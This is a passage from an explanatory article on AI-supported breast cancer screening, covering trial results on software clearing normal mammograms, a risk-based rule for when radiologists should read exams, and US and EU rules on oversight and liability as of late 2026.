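Two very large randomised trials should eventually show whether MASAI's results hold elsewhere. The UK's EDITH trial plans to include nearly 700,000 women, and PRISM in the US compares radiologists reading with and without AI. When MASAI's final results came out in early 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, so neither EDITH nor PRISM had reported by then. In September 2026, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in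 Screening Mammography* still listed a randomised trial in a second health system as a priority. PRISM won't answer the question about routing, because American radiologists normally read mammograms alone, so there is no second reading to save.

The best British evidence so far on replacing a reader is a simulation. Kelly and colleagues calculated that using Google's model as the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7% and reduce reading time by 32%.

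### When the model cleared exams alone

The most direct test of clearing mammograms without a reader is AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. It used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The software reported exams scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Every exam also had ordinary double reading without AI, so no woman depended on the software alone. The results, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, were:

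| | AI strategy | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy found 30 more cancers but recalled about 220 more women. The increase in recalls exceeded the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance.

The AI strategy found more cancers because radiologists with AI support found 54 that ordinary double reading had missed, although they also missed 13 that the software had correctly passed on to them. Clearing exams can only lose cancers. Double reading found 11 cancers among the 19,917 exams that the software had cleared, so if the programme had cleared those exams and read the others in the usual way, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198.

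Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were on tomosynthesis exams. Judging by the published workload reductions, the software cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis exams and 10,770 ordinary mammograms, or roughly 1.0 missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis exams and 0.2 per 1,000 cleared mammograms. The mammogram rate matches the rate MASAI's single readers found in the same score range. With so few cancers, the difference between the two types of exam is uncertain, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a cut-off chosen for mammography is equally safe for tomosynthesis.

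The paired design has a serious gap because it can't compare interval cancers between the two strategies when every woman received both. It also doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew nobody was checking the cleared exams. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, the researchers warn that leaving many exams unread would require additional quality checks.

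The Norwegian tomosynthesis evaluation discussed by Yao and Chae supports the same conclusion. In a simulation, having radiologists read only the exams the AI classified as high-risk cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

Outside breast screening, chest X-rays are the main candidate for reading by software alone. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, finds that software could handle 42% of X-rays alone on average, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. In a study of more than half a million X-rays, the share was 55%. If 3,000 out of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, software with 97.8% sensitivity would clear 66 of the abnormal ones. The harm would depend on whether those were old scars or early tumours, which an average sensitivity doesn't show.

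Diabetic eye screening has gone furthest in letting a model read images without a clinician. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. That trial led to the first US authorisation of a diagnostic AI that needs no clinician to interpret the image. The system could grade 96.1% of patients, so the rest needed another exam or a clinician.

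In diabetic eye screening, the alternative to the AI is often no eye exam at all. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, autonomous AI raised the share who completed screening to 100%. In breast screening, one or two experts would otherwise have read each mammogram the software clears, so autonomous reading has to meet a higher standard. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also ends the continual feedback on the system's answers, which makes later mistakes harder to notice.

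### Ranking by risk and ranking by who is right

MASAI, PRAIM and AITIC sorted exams by how likely they were to show cancer. The theoretical rule for deferral instead compares the model's chance of being right with the radiologist's. The two methods can give the same answer, and we can work out when they do.

Let p be the probability that an exam like this one shows cancer, s the radiologist's sensitivity on such exams and f the rate of false alarms. If a radiologist reads 1,000 of them, the reading finds 1,000 × p × s cancers that clearing would have missed. It also causes 1,000 × (1 − p) × f false alarms. Suppose a programme is willing to accept w false alarms to find one more cancer. Then a radiologist should read the exam if

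p × s × w > (1 − p) × f

If the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and w is 50, the software should clear exams with a risk below about 0.5 per 1,000. MASAI's exams scoring 1 to 7 would probably qualify, and those scoring 8 or 9 clearly wouldn't. If w is 200, the cut-off falls to about 0.13 per 1,000, and a radiologist should read nearly all the exams. The theoretical rule is usually written with w set to 1, but it would be absurd in cancer screening to count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

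As with a confidence threshold, a cut-off on the risk score is the best possible rule if s and f are the same for every exam, or vary too little to change the order of the exams. It fails when radiologists are much better at some exams than at others with the same risk. In this invented example, each group has 100,000 women and 50 cancers:

| | Fatty breasts | Dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
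| False alarm rate | 1% | 4% |
| Cancers found by reading | 45 | 25 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 22 | 160 |

A risk score does not distinguish between the two groups. With w at 50, radiologists should read the first group and leave the second to the software. That policy would be uncomfortable because it would miss 25 cancers that radiologists could have found. It might be better to offer the women in the second group an ultrasound or MRI scan.

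Risk is also an imperfect guide to which exams need a second reader. About 28% of the exams with MASAI's special flag led to a cancer diagnosis. If the first reader catches 95% of the cancers in such a group, a second reader has about 14 left to find per 1,000 exams. In a group with a risk of only 5% but much subtler tumours, of which the first reader catches 60%, there would be 20 left, so a second reader would be more useful there.

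Still, sorting by risk has a large practical advantage because it needs no records of how each radiologist reads. A programme could start with a risk cut-off and then use its own data to look for groups where radiologists do unusually well or badly.

### What the rules allow in late 2026

In the United States, regulations under the Mammography Quality Standards Act require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. A screening centre can use AI to assist a radiologist or reorder the worklist, but it can't let software clear mammograms alone. American regulators don't reject autonomous diagnosis in general, since they authorised IDx-DR.

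In Europe, a company can get software certified for autonomous reading before any screening programme allows it. Vara's certificate for clearing normal mammograms and Oxipit's for a comparable chest X-ray product let the companies sell the software for that purpose. The certificates don't override national screening rules or oblige anyone to use the software. Germany's programme, for instance, follows a binding guideline that requires two radiologists to read each exam. The PRAIM researchers call for guidelines to define when AI-supported reading could replace this double reading.

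Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override or stop them. These requirements won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest. They don't require a physician to check each image, though many people believe that EU law already requires a radiologist to approve every result. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) reports that readers of its scenarios repeatedly cited mandatory sign-off under the Act.

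Human oversight could therefore mean monitoring a system's overall performance, as Vara's site monitoring is meant to do, but no court has settled whether that is enough for a cancer screening programme. Continuous evaluation also takes staff and infrastructure that most radiology departments lack, as Beger and colleagues note. The EU's radiation protection directive may be a bigger obstacle than the AI Act, because it makes a practitioner responsible for the clinical evaluation of each medical exposure to radiation. Member states could reasonably disagree about whether a radiologist who approved the software but never saw the image has met that duty.

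The law also affects radiologists who do read the image. In PRAIM, they rejected about half of the safety-net alerts they saw. In MASAI, they recalled only 39% of the women whose exams had the special flag. Most of the dismissals were probably right, but each leaves a record that a radiologist overruled the AI. In a mock-jury experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, people were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed abnormality if an AI had detected it.

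Recalling a healthy woman rarely leads to a lawsuit, so a radiologist who worries about being sued has a reason to recall women whenever the AI flags something, even against their own judgement. These extra recalls could erase the low false alarm rate that made MASAI so successful. Sweden compensates injured patients through an insurance scheme that doesn't require them to prove negligence, so its radiologists may have felt freer to overrule the AI than American ones would.

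When software clears an exam alone, there is no reader to blame, so a claim would more likely target the manufacturer or the screening programme. Lång and colleagues give this legal uncertainty as one reason for leaving the final decision with radiologists in MASAI. From 9 December 2026, revised EU rules on defective products explicitly cover software, including AI. A patient would still have to show that the software was defective, which could be difficult if the manufacturer had disclosed that it would miss a small share of cancers.
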